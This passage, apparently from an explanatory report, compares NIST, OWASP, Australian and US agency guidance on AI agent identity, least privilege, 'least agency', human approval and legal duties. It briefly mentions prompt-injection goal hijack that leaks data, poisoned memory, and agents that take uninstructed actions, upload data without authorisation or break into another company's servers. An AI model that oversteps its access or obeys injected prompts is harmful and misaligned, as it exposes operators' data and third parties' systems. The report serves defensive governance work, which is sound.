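NIST's work on agent identity began with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Among other questions, they asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

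In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents that it says it designed in response to real incidents (OWASP, 2025). One entry is agent goal hijack, in which hidden prompts cause an agent to leak data. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows other entries, including unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

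| Source | Limits on the agent | Role of people | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Least privilege, isolation, and no broad access | Approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry |
| NIST's identity principles (Booth) | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Become involved as the stakes rise | Organisations that use agents, including for consumers |
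| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure and strict network lists | Senior leaders decide whether the risk of a run is acceptable | Organisations that train and test advanced agents |
| OWASP | Least privilege and "least agency" | Oversee the agent | Security teams |

The six-agency guidance is the most restrictive. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also suggests considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of handing it to an agent. But it recommends controls for high-stakes actions too, such as requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk work. Until standards mature, the guidance favours putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

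NIST concentrates on the agent's identity and what it may access. In its principles, NIST separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and calls for deterministic access decisions. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems.

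TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains OWASP's "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Two agents with the same permission to send invoices have equal privilege, but one that asks before sending each invoice has less agency than one that decides for itself. Least agency favours the agent that asks, unless the task requires the other. Applied literally to the disposable container described above, the principle would restrict the agent without preventing any harm.

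The October testing practices cover fewer kinds of failure than their controls could prevent. They use the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.) National Law Review explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Anthropic's phishing exercise would therefore not count as a control incident, although a strict list of permitted network destinations could stop both that kind of theft and an agent's own unauthorised upload.

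### Advice and binding law

None of these documents is law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say their guidance is general and not legal advice. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST describes the October practices as voluntary. OWASP has no power to make law.

A company may still have legal duties that apply to its agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whatever software handles it. In the US, the October practices distinguish legal duties, such as any obligation to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA, from voluntary reports about an agent's behaviour. One event can fall into both categories. If a test agent breaks into another company's servers, the break-in is both a control incident caused by the agent and a cybersecurity incident affecting the servers.

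Contracts can also make advice binding. A hospital could require a supplier to isolate its agent, limit the agent's credentials and report incidents within a day. Participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

Authorities can investigate even where no law requires a particular control. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (Karliner, SC Media). OpenAI has to respond to the subpoena, but the investigation does not show that the company broke the law or that the law required a particular kind of sandbox.
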